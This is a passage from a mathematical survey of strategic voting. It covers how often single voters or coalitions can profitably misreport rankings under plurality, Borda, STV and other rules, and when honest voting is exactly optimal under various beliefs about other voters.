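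Nobody would want to use this rule, because it can never elect C, even if every voter puts C first. If everyone in an electorate of 10,001 puts A first, B wins. Under any belief with full support, A and B each win a large election with probability close to 1/2, whatever the voters think of them. The gain from lying is small because the ballots, honest or not, have almost no effect on these probabilities.

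So we cannot distinguish good rules from bad ones by a guarantee for each fixed belief, or by the speed at which the gain vanishes at one belief. A guarantee over a whole class of beliefs does distinguish plurality from the parity rule. Plurality's susceptibility shrinks like 1/√N, but the parity rule's is 1 for every N, because a voter may be certain that nobody else will put A first, in which case she decides the election alone.

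### Beliefs close to certainty

Full support excludes that last belief but not the beliefs near it. The table compares the parity rule's largest gain with plurality's worst case.

| | 100 other voters | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity rule, p = 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁹⁷⁰ |
| Parity rule, p = 0.01 | 0.13 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸⁸ |
| Parity rule, p = 0.001 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
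| Parity rule, p = 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Plurality, worst belief | 0.080 | 0.025 | 0.0080 |

To bring the parity rule's gain down to 0.01 takes about 2.3/p other voters, or 23,000 if p is 0.0001. Every p strictly between 0 and 1 has some n₀, so the rule is strategy-proof in the large. But if p is 1/N, the gain is close to e⁻², or 0.135, however large N is. No single ε(n) that goes to zero can cover all full-support beliefs. (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's limit must also rely on some condition that excludes this case, since here all the voters have an influence of 0.135 at once.)

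The theorem allows for this because its constant C grows without limit as the belief nears certainty. The likelihood ratio stays close to 1 only if the others submit many ballots of both kinds, so that one more ballot makes little difference to either count. If φ(P) and φ(P′) are both 0.001 and there are 10,000 other voters, she expects ten ballots of each kind, and the direct formula gives a bound of 0.18. If φ(P) is 1/N, she expects one ballot P, and the bound is at least 0.4 for any N.

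In large auctions, too, a bidder can gain by misreporting if her belief lacks full support. In an example of Azevedo and Budish, two units are for sale per bidder, and one bidder is certain that everyone else will ask for two units at $100. By asking for one unit instead of two, she lowers the price from $100 to zero, however large the auction. Full support is a simple way to exclude such certainty, but Azevedo and Budish observe that it is stronger than necessary, because uncertainty matters only where it affects the price. Similarly, only p matters under the parity rule, so the voter can rule out any number of rankings without raising her gain as long as p stays away from 0 and 1.

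With many candidates, each ranking has a small probability even if a voter considers all rankings equally likely. Ten candidates can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and under that belief the bound for an arbitrary anonymous rule falls below 0.01 only with more than 11 billion other voters, compared with about 19,000 for three candidates. Plurality needs only about 32,000 other voters with ten candidates because it uses only the first place on each ballot, so the bound depends on the probability of each first choice, here one in ten. Azevedo and Budish acknowledge that one can seldom tell from a convergence rate whether 1,000 participants is a large number, because convergence is often slow or has a large constant.

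## How often one voter could manipulate a random electorate

An expected gain depends on a voter's belief, her utilities and the false ranking she picks before she knows the other ballots. An older line of research leaves all of that out and counts profiles. Suppose n voters draw their rankings at random and everyone can see the result. If at least one voter could now get a winner she prefers by changing only her own ballot, the profile is manipulable. Under impartial culture, where each voter independently holds each of the m! rankings with equal probability, the chance of drawing such a profile is the share of manipulable profiles among all (m!)ⁿ. (The share can be positive while every voter's expected gain is zero, because a voter who cannot see the profile does not know which lie would work.)

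### Counting near-ties

Suppose three candidates compete under plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking, and C trails. A single voter can gain by changing the winner from A to B only if A and B tie, and from B to A only if B leads A by exactly one vote. The voters who can do this are C's supporters who prefer whichever of A and B is losing, and a large electorate almost certainly contains some.

Under impartial culture, the difference between A's and B's tallies has mean zero and a standard deviation of √(2n/3). It takes each of the two critical values with probability about 0.49/√n, and C trails both A and B about half the time. With three pairs of candidates and two critical values for each, the share of manipulable profiles is about

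3 · 2 · ½ · 0.49/√n = 1.47/√n.

The probability that a single voter could manipulate a random profile is 15 per cent with 100 voters, 1.5 per cent with 10,000 and 0.15 per cent with a million. In a manipulable profile, about a sixth of the voters could each manipulate it alone.

*On asymptotic strategy-proofness of the plurality and the run-off rules* (Slinko 2002) proved that, for any number of candidates, the share of manipulable profiles under the plurality and run-off rules is at most K/√n, where K does not depend on n. It also proved a lower bound of the same order for plurality. A companion paper, *On Asymptotic Strategy-Proofness of Classical Social Choice Rules* (2000), extends the upper bound to all the classical rules.

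Baharad and Neeman (2002), in *The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules*, study all scoring rules, which give fixed points for each place on a ballot and elect the candidate with the most points. Let s be the points for first place minus the points for last place. A coalition of k voters can change the gap between two candidates by at most a constant times ks, so it can reverse their order only if the gap is already that small. The gap is a sum over n voters of terms with mean zero. By the central limit theorem, it is roughly normal with standard deviation σ√n for a constant σ, so the chance that it lands in a window of fixed width falls like 1/√n.

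The proof needs every voter to be equally likely to hold any ranking, because this makes the mean gap zero, but it does not need voters' preferences to be independent. Baharad and Neeman let neighbours' preferences be correlated if the correlations fade fast enough with distance to have a finite sum and the sequence of voters is ergodic, which implies that long-run averages settle at fixed values.

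They suspect that their condition also covers a well-known urn model, but it can't, because the long-run shares in the urn are random. The urn starts with one ball for each ranking, and each voter draws a ball and puts it back with another for the same ranking. This produces impartial anonymous culture, in which every list of counts is equally likely, and the rate is different. Slinko (2002), in *On Asymptotic Coalitional Strategy-Proofness of Social Choice Rules under the IAC Assumption*, shows that k voters can manipulate at most a share Ck/n of these lists under scoring rules and rules that eliminate candidates in stages. This is the same 1/N rate that comes from a voter's uncertainty about the vote shares.

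For the Borda count with three candidates, Baharad and Neeman calculated that one voter could reverse a given pair of candidates 22.5 per cent of the time with six other voters, 10.1 per cent with 30 and 7.9 per cent with 50. Counting all pairs, as for plurality above, gives about 0.85/√n, or 12 per cent with 50 voters. So under impartial culture Borda is manipulable less often than plurality, although its susceptibility, which is measured only at the worst belief, is at least as high.

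For Condorcet methods, the manipulable share of profiles again falls like 1/√n where one candidate beats every rival. But with three candidates, about 8.8 per cent of profiles in a large electorate have no such Condorcet winner, and how many of these one voter can manipulate depends on the rule. Under Copeland's rule the manipulable share still goes to zero, because a few voters can seldom reverse a majority. Baharad and Neeman construct a rule that uses the parity rule when there is no Condorcet winner, so a single voter can manipulate nearly all of those profiles, however large the electorate. Because their rule is anonymous, a voter's expected gain from manipulating it still vanishes as the electorate grows, for any fixed i.i.d. belief with full support.

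### A lower bound for every reasonable rule

Under impartial culture, manipulable profiles cannot be exponentially rare unless the voting rule is close to one that nobody can manipulate.

A rule f is ε-far from non-manipulable if turning it into any non-manipulable rule requires changing the winner at a fraction of at least ε of all profiles. The non-manipulable rules are those that elect one fixed voter's favourite from a fixed set of candidates, and those that choose between two fixed candidates and never make a candidate lose by gaining support. Plurality with three candidates is about ⅓-far in a large electorate. Each candidate wins at about a third of profiles, so restricting the rule to two possible winners means changing the winner at about a third of them, and making it a dictatorship means changing the winner at about two thirds.

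Three groups of researchers proved lower bounds on the manipulable share. A neutral rule treats all candidates alike, so renaming them on every ballot renames the winner in the same way.

| | Candidates | Rules | Manipulable share at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | all | a constant times ε⁶/n |
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | neutral | a constant times ε²/n |
| Isaksson and colleagues | m ≥ 4 | neutral | 10⁻⁴ ε² n⁻³ m⁻³⁰ |
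| Mossel and Rácz | m ≥ 3 | all | 10⁻³⁹ ε¹⁵ n⁻⁶⁷ m⁻¹⁶⁶ |

In their paper on three alternatives, Friedgut and colleagues define a voter's manipulation power as the probability that, in a random profile, she benefits from replacing her ranking with a random one. They prove that the voters' powers sum to at least a constant times ε⁶, so at least one voter's power is at least 1/n of that bound. Under plurality, each voter's power is about 0.08/√n, so the sum is much larger, about 0.08√n.

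Their proof shows that if a rule has little manipulation power, C's position on the ballots has little effect on its choice between A and B. With every voter's ranking of A against B fixed, each voter can place C above both, between them or below both. Suppose one voter moves C down her ballot and the winner changes from A to something else. If the new winner is B, she prefers the same one of A and B before and after the move, so one of her two ballots is a profitable lie for a voter whose true ranking is the other. If the new winner is C, she gains by the move if she originally preferred C to A, and by undoing it if she preferred A. So if C's position often affected the choice between A and B, there would be many profitable lies.

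A rule that hardly uses C in this way almost satisfies one of the conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem, which is about rules that combine voters' rankings into a social ranking. Friedgut and colleagues build such a ranking rule from f, show that it seldom produces cycles, and apply quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem. These imply that the ranking rule is close to a dictatorship or nearly always puts one candidate at the same end of the ranking. It follows that f is close to a dictatorship or to a rule with only two possible winners.

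*The Geometry of Manipulation*, by Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, instead treats each profile as a point and joins two points if they differ in one ballot. The rule divides the points into one region for each winner. If the rule is neutral and far from a dictatorship, the border between the A and B regions is large, and so is the one between the C and D regions. The proof draws a path from each place on the first border to each place on the second. Somewhere along each path the border changes, and near that place at least three winners are possible. By the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, there is then a manipulable profile nearby. The rest of the proof limits how many paths can lead to the same manipulable profile.

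Neutrality is a restrictive assumption because few ordinary rules satisfy it exactly. If two voters disagree about two candidates, an anonymous rule has to break the tie by the candidates' names. The alphabetical tie-break used here for plurality isn't neutral either. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, also give the example of candidates who stay on the ballot but cannot take office, such as a dead man who received 828 votes in a 2010 election for the New York State Senate.

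Without neutrality, the two large borders may share a candidate. Suppose one voter can often change the winner from A to B and another can often change it from A to C. If both can do so at the same profile, fixing all the other ballots leaves a two-voter rule with at least three possible winners and no dictator. The original theorem then gives a manipulable profile that differs from this one in at most two ballots.

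Mossel and Rácz therefore have to show that the two conditions often hold together. In the main case, the first depends almost entirely on how voters rank A against B, and the second on how they rank A against C. These rankings are correlated, and an inequality called reverse hypercontractivity implies that if neither condition is too rare, both hold together reasonably often. For the remaining cases, they use arguments about the size of borders, as Isaksson and colleagues do.

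Mossel and Rácz measure a rule's distance from the non-manipulable rules, whereas the two earlier theorems use its distance from the rules with at most two possible winners. The parity rule, for example, has only two possible winners, so the earlier theorems give no bound for it, even though practically every profile is manipulable.

The general bounds are far too low to be useful numerical estimates. For plurality with four candidates and 10,000 voters, the third row of the table gives 5 × 10⁻³⁵ (with neutral tie-breaking) and the last row gives less than 10⁻⁴¹¹, while the actual share is about 2 per cent. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them.

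Because the bounds are polynomial in n, no family of rules can have a manipulable share that falls like e^(−cn) when the number of candidates and ε are fixed. ε must stay fixed because a rule can get closer to a dictatorship as the electorate grows. Isaksson and colleagues mention rules, studied by Stefan Maus and others, that have the fewest possible manipulable profiles and are exponentially close to dictatorships.

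The theorem also depends on the uniform distribution. Friedgut and colleagues observe that no such theorem can hold for every distribution, because for any rule, some distribution produces only non-manipulable profiles. Even when beliefs are i.i.d. with full support, the probability of a manipulable profile under plurality is exponentially small if one candidate has a clear lead. Mossel and Rácz list the extension to other distributions as an open problem in *Election Manipulation* (2012).

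The theorems also bear on a 1989 proposal by John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick, who hoped that a voting rule might be protected from manipulation if a beneficial lie were too hard to compute. Isaksson and colleagues show that a voter does not need to compute much. If a random voter shuffles four neighbouring candidates on her ballot, the lie succeeds with a probability that is at worst polynomially small in n and m. But only a few voters might account for these successes, so it remains open whether most voters could find a successful lie.

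*The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) shows that, under impartial culture, the probability that one voter could manipulate the election is of order exactly 1/√n for many familiar rules, including scoring rules with integer points and the single transferable vote. A single voter is less likely to be able to make the lowest-scoring candidate win, because all m candidates must be nearly tied. Under most scoring rules, the probability of that is of order (1/√n)^(m−1), or 1/n with three candidates.

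### Groups of about √n voters

A small bound on what one voter can do does not imply a small bound for a group acting together. Under impartial culture, the margin of victory is of order √n, so a group of that order is enough to overturn it.

Pritchard and Wilson (2009), in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, study the smallest coalition that could profit by lying if all its members prefer the new winner and nobody else reacts. They divide its size by √n and find the limiting distribution under each scoring rule. For plurality the smallest coalition is about as large as the winner's lead over the runner-up. For Borda it is about the lead divided by m − 2, the number of points by which one recruit can shift the margin. With three candidates and 10,000 voters, their formulas give the following chances that a coalition of at most a given size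 could manipulate:

| Coalition size | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 14% | 8% |
| 50 | 60% | 38% |
| 100 | 89% | 66% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 93% |

With a million voters the same percentages apply to coalitions ten times as large, so 1,000 people, or 0.1 per cent of the electorate, could manipulate a plurality election 89 per cent of the time. In principle there are enough voters to recruit, because under plurality about a sixth of the electorate supports the third candidate and prefers the runner-up to the winner.

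Anti-plurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places, is the exception. A coalition can move its last places from the third candidate to the winner, but the third candidate then has fewer last places and may overtake the runner-up. With three candidates and a large electorate, half of all profiles cannot be manipulated by a coalition of any size.

The ranking of the other rules changes with the number of candidates. By Pritchard and Wilson's formulas, manipulating Borda takes a larger coalition than manipulating plurality for any number of candidates. With five or more candidates, it takes a larger coalition still to manipulate the half-approval rule, which gives one point to each candidate in the top half of a voter's ranking (rounded down). Pritchard and Slinko, in *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, reach the same ordering with a related measure,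 by which Borda is the best scoring rule for three or four candidates and half-approval is the best for more.

Slinko's *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?* proves that the share of elections k voters can manipulate is at most D·k/√n, where D depends only on the number of candidates and the rule. The bound holds for every n, provided that each place on the ballot earns strictly more points than the next. The proof uses no normal approximation. Slinko fixes how everyone ranks the candidates other than A and considers all the ways of inserting A into the n ballots. If one insertion puts A at least as high as another does on every ballot, and higher on some, it gives A a strictly larger lead over any other candidate B. No two insertions that give A the same lead over B can therefore be related in this way, and a theorem from combinatorics limits any collection with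 this property to a share of order 1/√n of all insertions.

A coalition's chance of successful manipulation rises gradually with its size. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) proves that nearly all common rules have no sharp threshold at c√n voters for any c. In the experiments in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), a coalition of about √n voters could make a randomly chosen candidate win about half the time.

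Pritchard and Wilson chose impartial culture because it makes close races typical. Xia's *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate A Voting System?* allows any i.i.d. distribution of votes and a broad class of rules, in which each ballot adds whole numbers to a set of tallies and the winner depends only on the order of the tallies. As the number of voters n grows, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, the number of ballots that someone has to change to reach a given goal is zero, of order √n, or of order n, or else no number is enough.

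All four cases occur under plurality. No votes need to change when the goal is to elect someone who is already winning. The number needed is of order √n when the top two candidates have equal expected shares. If A, B and C have expected shares of 45, 40 and 15 per cent, about a third of C's supporters would have to move to B for her to win, which is order n. If A's expected share is 60 per cent, no coalition of the other candidates' supporters can stop her from winning. Xia gives no rate of convergence and does not say which case is the most common. The result also depends on its restriction on rules. With two candidates and a rule that elects B only if she leads by at least n^(3/4) votes, electing B from an evenly divided electorate would require changing order n^(3/4) votes, which is none of the four cases.

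These results concern what a coalition could do if it knew the ballots. An organized coalition would still have to find its members, agree on a plan and keep the plan from people who might respond. But √n voters can also act together without organizing. In a town of 10,000 voters, a hundred readers who follow the same newspaper column's advice may be enough. A guarantee that each of them gains almost nothing by lying alone does not cover this case.

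### Measuring the single transferable vote

In *The Strategy of Single Transferable Vote*, Carrasco, McLennan and colleagues (2025) compare how often a single voter can manipulate different rules under impartial anonymous culture. In a large electorate, the share of profiles that one voter can manipulate is a constant divided by the number of voters, n. To compare these constants, they calculate the volume of the set of vote shares at which two candidates tie and the tie decides the election, and divide it by the volume of all vote shares at which two given candidates have equally many first places. This ratio measures how often a lie could work, but not how many voters could tell it or how much they would gain.

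Under the single transferable vote, a voter can lie to save her second choice at the expense of her favourite, or to give her favourite a weaker opponent in the final. In one example, C has 40 per cent of first places, A and B have 30 each, all of A's supporters prefer B to C, and B's supporters divide equally between A and C. If A goes out first, B beats C by 60 to 40. If B goes out first, C beats A by 55 to 45. C's supporters can gain by ranking A first so that B goes out. Each C supporter who does this changes the margin between A and B by one vote, whereas an A supporter who ranks B first changes it by two.

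| | Three candidates | Four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Single transferable vote | 0.199 | 0.169 |
| Runoff between the top two | 0.199 | 0.150 |
| Coombs (repeatedly drops whoever has the most last places) | 0.285 | 0.114 |
| Plurality | 0.407 | 0.260 |

The plurality figure for three candidates corrects the 0.0623 printed by Carrasco and colleagues, which would make plurality the least manipulable rule in the column and contradict their own conclusion. If A and B each have a share p of first places, the density of such profiles under impartial anonymous culture is proportional to p²(1 − 2p), and C trails when p is above ⅓. Integrating this density from ⅓ to ½ and dividing by its integral from 0 to ½ gives 11/27, or 0.407. With 10,000 voters, this figure implies that about 0.03 per cent of plurality profiles are manipulable, compared with 1.5 per cent under impartial culture.

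Carrasco and colleagues conclude that the single transferable vote is the least manipulable of the rules they compare. In their figures it is less manipulable than plurality, but with four candidates the runoff and Coombs are both less manipulable than it is. The draft also contains a theorem that the chance of manipulation under the single transferable vote falls exponentially in n. This cannot be right under their model, where the chance is asymptotically proportional to 1/n. The proof treats the vote shares as fixed, although in the model they are random.

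With four candidates, most opportunities to gain by lying come from ties when three candidates remain. These account for 0.120 of the 0.169, and first-round ties account for the other 0.049. To exploit a first-round tie, a voter has to predict who would survive under two different sequences of eliminations. Carrasco and colleagues therefore think it reasonable to advise voters to ignore every round except the one with three candidates left.

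## Beliefs under which honest voting is exactly optimal

Under impartial culture, the share of plurality profiles that one voter could manipulate is of order 1/√n. But a voter who cannot see the other ballots may have nothing to gain from a false ranking, whatever the size of the electorate.

Take the supporter of C who ranks B second and A last, with utilities 1, 0.9 and 0. Suppose she thinks that every other voter is equally likely to put A, B or C first. Suppose also that the rule settles ties by lot instead of alphabetically, so that it treats the candidates alike. If she votes for a candidate, that candidate wins with some probability w, and each of the other two wins with a smaller probability v. By symmetry, w and v are the same whichever candidate she picks. A vote for x is therefore worth

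v · (u(A) + u(B) + u(C)) + (w − v) · u(x),

which is largest when x is her favourite. With 10,000 other voters, w is about 0.3382 and v about 0.3309, so voting for B instead of C would cost her 0.0007. The argument works for any number of candidates. It uses only first places, so she can believe anything she likes about how the others rank the rest.

Some profiles are still manipulable. If ten other ballots split 4–4–2 between A, B and C, her honest ballot leaves A and B to draw lots, while a vote for B elects B and raises her expected utility by 0.45. But if they split 4–2–4, her honest ballot elects C, while a vote for B leaves A and C to draw lots and lowers her expected utility by 0.5. The two splits are equally likely under her belief. For every list of ballots at which voting for B helps her, swapping the totals of B and C gives an equally likely list at which it hurts her at least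 as much.

### When the favourite is not behind

Comparing mirror images also works for other i.i.d. beliefs. If each ballot is for B with probability p_B and for C with probability p_C, a 4–4–2 split is (p_B/p_C)² times as likely as a 4–2–4 split. If no candidate has a larger expected share than the voter's favourite, the harmful split is at least as likely as the helpful one, so honesty is exactly optimal whatever her utilities. A's supporters meet this condition in the race with shares of 45, 40 and 15 per cent.

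A voter can gain by lying if she likes another candidate almost as much as her favourite and that candidate has a larger expected share, however slightly, provided there are at least three voters and a third candidate who might get votes. So a single i.i.d. belief makes honesty exactly optimal for the supporters of every candidate only if all the expected shares are equal. When the shares are nearly equal, the gain from lying is small. With expected shares of 34, 33 and 33 per cent for A, B and C and 10,000 other voters, a supporter of C who likes A almost as much gains at most about 0.0014 by voting for A. At plurality's worst belief, with ties settled by lot, the maximum gain is 0.0049.

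Whether honest voting is exactly optimal also depends on the tie-break. Suppose there is only one other voter, ties go to the first candidate in the alphabet, and a voter ranks the candidates C, A, B. If she votes honestly, B wins when the other voter puts B first. If she votes for A, A is certain to win, so she should lie if she likes A nearly as much as C. With equal shares and a large electorate, she can still gain about 0.4/N by lying under this tie-break, or 0.00004 with 10,000 other voters.

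### The uniform belief

d’Aspremont and Peleg introduced the general condition in 1988, in work on committees. A voting rule is ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible (OBIC) under given beliefs if no voter can raise her expected utility with a false ranking, whatever her true ranking and whatever utility function is consistent with it, provided that the others vote honestly. In other words, the expected gain is zero for everybody. Equivalently, for every k, an honest ballot gives the voter the best possible chance that one of her top k candidates wins. The definition lets a voter's belief about the others depend on her own ranking, which becomes important below.

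Majumdar and Sen (2004), in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, proved that a large class of rules is OBIC under the uniform belief (impartial culture). The class consists of the neutral rules that satisfy elementary monotonicity, meaning that the winner still wins if one voter moves it up one place on her ballot.

When the belief is uniform and the rule is neutral, a candidate's chance of winning depends only on her place on the voter's ballot. Let w_k be the chance of the candidate in k-th place. If the voter swaps the candidates in places k and k + 1, the one who moves up still wins in every case where she won before, so her chance cannot fall, and w_k is at least w_(k+1). A dishonest ballot only assigns the same m chances to the candidates in a different order. An honest ballot is therefore optimal, because it gives the largest chance to the voter's favourite, the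 next largest to the second choice, and so on.

For 10,000 other voters and three candidates, a normal approximation gives these chances:

| Place on her ballot | Plurality | Borda | Anti-plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33.82% | 33.76% | 33.58% |
| Second | 33.09% | 33.33% | 33.58% |
| Third | 33.09% | 32.91% | 32.84% |

Burying a rival under Borda therefore doesn't help the voter here. If a voter ranks A, B, C but submits A, C, B, A's chance of winning stays the same and C gets the chance that B would have had.

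All scoring rules belong to the class if they break ties neutrally, for example by following one fixed voter's ranking. *A Foundation for Dominant Strategy Voting Mechanisms* (Mishra, 2014) lists Copeland's rule and other Condorcet methods among the monotone rules. The single transferable vote is not monotone, so the theorem does not cover it. It could still be OBIC, because the argument only needs candidates' chances of winning to fall from first place on the ballot to last. Semin Kim shows that when the candidates are symmetric in advance, essentially every rule that uses only rankings and is Pareto efficient in expectation gives voters no reason to lie.

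### Almost all independent beliefs

Majumdar and Sen's second theorem is a negative result about beliefs in which voters' rankings are independent but may have different distributions. With at least three candidates, a deterministic rule must be a dictatorship if it always elects a candidate whom everyone ranks first and is OBIC under even one "generic" belief of this kind.

A belief is generic if no two sets of lists of the other voters' ballots have the same probability. Mishra explains that the non-generic beliefs are the solutions of finitely many equations and so have total volume zero. Almost all beliefs are therefore generic, in the sense that a belief picked at random from a continuous range would be generic with probability 1. The uniform belief is as far from generic as possible, since it gives every list the same probability.

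To see where dictatorship comes from, suppose one voter ranks A, B, C, another ranks A, C, B, and both care almost only about whether A wins. If submitting ABC gave A a better chance than submitting ACB, the second voter would lie, and if it gave A a worse chance, the first would. So for honest voting to be optimal for both voters under the same independent belief, the two ballots must give A exactly the same chance.

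Bhargava, Majumdar and Sen (2015), in *Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs*, give an example with two voters. Suppose that if the first voter submits ABC, A wins when the second submits ABC, BCA or CAB, and that if the first submits ACB, A wins when the second submits BAC or BCA. Honesty then requires

φ(BAC) = φ(ABC) + φ(CAB).

Probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 satisfy this. If the first rises to 0.201 and the probability of some other ranking falls by 0.001, one of the two types of voter has a reason to lie. This is why a rule that is OBIC at the uniform belief can stop being OBIC when the belief changes slightly.

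Under a generic belief, two sets of ballots with the same probability must be the same set, so the order of B and C below A never affects whether A wins. Mishra extends this by showing that swapping any two neighbours on a ballot can change the winner only from one of the two to the other. He then shows that any rule that has this property and elects unanimous favourites must be strategy-proof, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it is a dictatorship.

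The theorem implies less about large elections than it seems to. I.i.d. beliefs are not generic once there are two or more other voters, because swapping two voters' ballots doesn't change the probability of a list of ballots. Leung and colleagues take the result as a reason to assume that ballots are identically distributed as well as independent. Requiring honesty to be optimal under every i.i.d. belief at once is a separate and much stronger condition. The theorem also concerns only whether the expected gain from dishonest voting is exactly zero. For a given rule and electorate, this gain varies continuously with the belief, so under a neutral, monotone rule, a voter whose belief is close enough to uniform can expect to gain very little.

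A rule can also be OBIC without being sensible. Mishra describes an election with three voters and two candidates in which the candidate with fewer votes wins unless the vote is unanimous. An honest ballot elects a voter's preferred candidate exactly when the other two voters agree, and a false ballot does so exactly when they disagree. Two i.i.d. voters agree with probability at least ½, so honesty is optimal under every i.i.d. belief. It is optimal under many generic beliefs too, which shows that the negative theorem requires a third candidate. The theorem also requires a deterministic rule, since *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules* proves that with two voters, some anonymous and efficient randomised rules other than random dictatorship are OBIC under a generic independent belief.

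### Beliefs centred on the voter's own ranking

The two inequalities force an equality because voters with different rankings hold the same belief. But a voter who has studied the candidates carefully may expect others to have reached similar conclusions, and her belief would then depend on her own ranking. In that case the two inequalities involve different probabilities and can both be strict.

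The Mallows model describes opinions that scatter around a central ranking. The probability of a ranking is proportional to θ^d, where d is the number of candidate pairs it orders differently from the central ranking and θ lies between 0 and 1. All rankings are equally likely when θ is 1, and the probability of the central ranking approaches 1 as θ approaches 0. The following table gives the probabilities for θ = 0.5 and the central ranking A, B, C. Its last two columns are for a Borda election with one other voter, discussed below.

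| Other voter's ranking | Pairs reversed | Probability | Chance A wins if she submits ABC | Chance A wins if she submits ACB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 8/21 | 1 | 1 |
| ACB | 1 | 4/21 | 1 | 1 |
| BAC | 1 | 4/21 | 1/2 | 1 |
| BCA | 2 | 2/21 | 0 | 1/3 |
| CAB | 2 | 2/21 | 1 | 1/2 |
| CBA | 3 | 1/21 | 1/3 | 0 |

Another voter puts A first with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7.

*Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs* (Halpern, Li and Procaccia, 2023) derives two kinds of belief from this model. A confident voter takes her own ranking to be the central one, so her belief is i.i.d. but differs from that of a voter with another ranking. An unconfident voter thinks her ranking was drawn from a model whose centre she does not know. She considers every centre equally likely before seeing her own ranking and favours centres close to it afterwards, and her belief is then a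 mixture of i.i.d. beliefs. With θ = 0.5, a confident voter who ranks A over B over C expects them to get about 57, 29 and 14 per cent of first places, while an unconfident voter with the same ranking expects about 43, 33 and 24 per cent.

The main positive result is that plurality is OBIC under both kinds of belief, for any θ and any number of candidates and voters. Halpern and colleagues prove this for a wider class of beliefs, which they call top-choice correlated. A voter might know every candidate's total, except which of two totals belongs to her favourite and which to a rival. Her belief is in the class if, in every such case, she thinks her favourite is at least as likely as the rival to have the larger total. The class also contains beliefs from the Thurstone–Mosteller model, in which each voter perceives the candidates' merits with random error, and the Plackett–Luce model, in which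 a voter fills her ballot from the top, choosing each time among the remaining candidates with probabilities proportional to fixed weights.

As in the case of equal shares, the proof pairs each helpful list of ballots with its mirror image. For a confident voter with θ = 0.5 who considers voting for B instead of A, a split of 2–4–4 is helpful, and its mirror image, 4–2–4, is harmful and now four times as likely as the helpful split.

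The proof assumes that ties are broken at random. Halpern and colleagues say their results would also hold with any deterministic tie-breaking rule, but this cannot be true when ties are broken alphabetically. In the earlier two-voter example, voting for A guarantees that A wins whatever the voter believes about the other vote, so the lie still benefits the voter under Mallows beliefs.

A more serious doubt is whether voters hold such beliefs. Supporters of a candidate polling at 15 per cent do not if they trust the polls, and they are the voters who have a reason to vote dishonestly under plurality. The theorem therefore fits an election without polls, or one in which people overestimate their own side's support.

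### Other rules under Mallows beliefs

Halpern and colleagues show that with three candidates and θ at most 0.988, every scoring rule except plurality stops being OBIC when there are enough voters, for both confident and unconfident voters. A voter can gain by ranking her second choice last. Consider a confident voter who ranks A, B, C. She believes B is A's closest rival, so she thinks A is more likely to tie for first place with B than with C. Submitting A, C, B takes points from B and gives them to C, which helps A in a tie with B but hurts A in a tie with C. The probabilities of both ties fall exponentially as the electorate grows, but the probability of a tie with C falls faster, so in a large enough electorate the lie raises A's chance of winning.

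Under the Borda count, a voter can gain by lying with any θ below 1 and any number of voters from two upwards. The last two columns of the table above show the case of two voters. The lie helps A if the other voter submits BAC or BCA and hurts A equally if the other submits CAB or CBA. Under the uniform belief these effects cancel. With θ = 0.5, BAC is twice as likely as CAB, and BCA is twice as likely as CBA, so the lie raises A's chance of winning by 4/63, or about 6 percentage points.

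This gain shrinks quickly toward zero as the number of voters grows. With θ = 0.5, it is about 10⁻⁴ with 100 other voters and below 10⁻²²⁵ with 10,000, by a normal approximation combined with Chernoff's method. The gain is larger when the voter expects opinion to be nearly even, and is about 0.0013 at θ = 0.988 with 10,000 other voters. Under these beliefs, plurality and Borda therefore differ mostly in the sign of the gain, and the difference matters in a large electorate only if voters respond to tiny gains or expect a close race.

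Some rules close to plurality are OBIC in small electorates. One such rule gives four points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last. With three voters, any candidate with two first places wins, so second places affect the result only if each candidate has one first place. In this electorate, the rule is OBIC for confident voters with any θ below 1.

For two Condorcet methods, Halpern and colleagues computed the chances of winning under every possible lie, with three candidates, 2 to 50 voters and θ equal to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They found these failures:

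| Rule | Confident voters | Unconfident voters |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Fails whenever the number of voters is even | Always fails |
| Minimax | Fails except with 3 voters | Fails except with 6 voters and θ = 0.75 |

They expect their negative results to extend to more than three candidates but have not proved it. They also do not rule out that some other reasonable rule matches plurality.

### Other kinds of correlation

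Earlier work found that it is easy to construct a correlated belief under which a given rule is OBIC. Bhargava and colleagues call a belief positively correlated if, for every k, the voter thinks it more likely that all the others share her top k candidates than that they all share any other particular set of k. They prove that every neutral rule that has elementary monotonicity and elects unanimous favourites is OBIC under some such belief arbitrarily close to the uniform one, and stays OBIC if the belief shifts slightly. However, their proof tailors the belief to the rule, making each voter slightly optimistic that the others' ballots will produce a result she likes. *Correction to "Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs"* (Bose and Roy, 2022) gives a counterexample to a separate theorem in Bhargava and colleagues' paper, about which rules can be OBIC under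 such beliefs, and supplies a new condition.

It is much harder for a rule to make honest voting optimal under all positively correlated beliefs. *Robust incentive compatibility of voting rules with positively correlated beliefs* (Majumdar and Sen, 2021) shows that a Pareto efficient rule that is OBIC under every belief in the paper's class must be dictatorial. The paper defines correlation by a distance between rankings. Since plurality is efficient and not dictatorial, the class must contain beliefs under which a plurality voter gains by lying. If efficiency is not required, one rule that is OBIC under all these beliefs elects a fixed default candidate unless every voter ranks the same other candidate first. Halpern and colleagues consider this rule clearly impractical.

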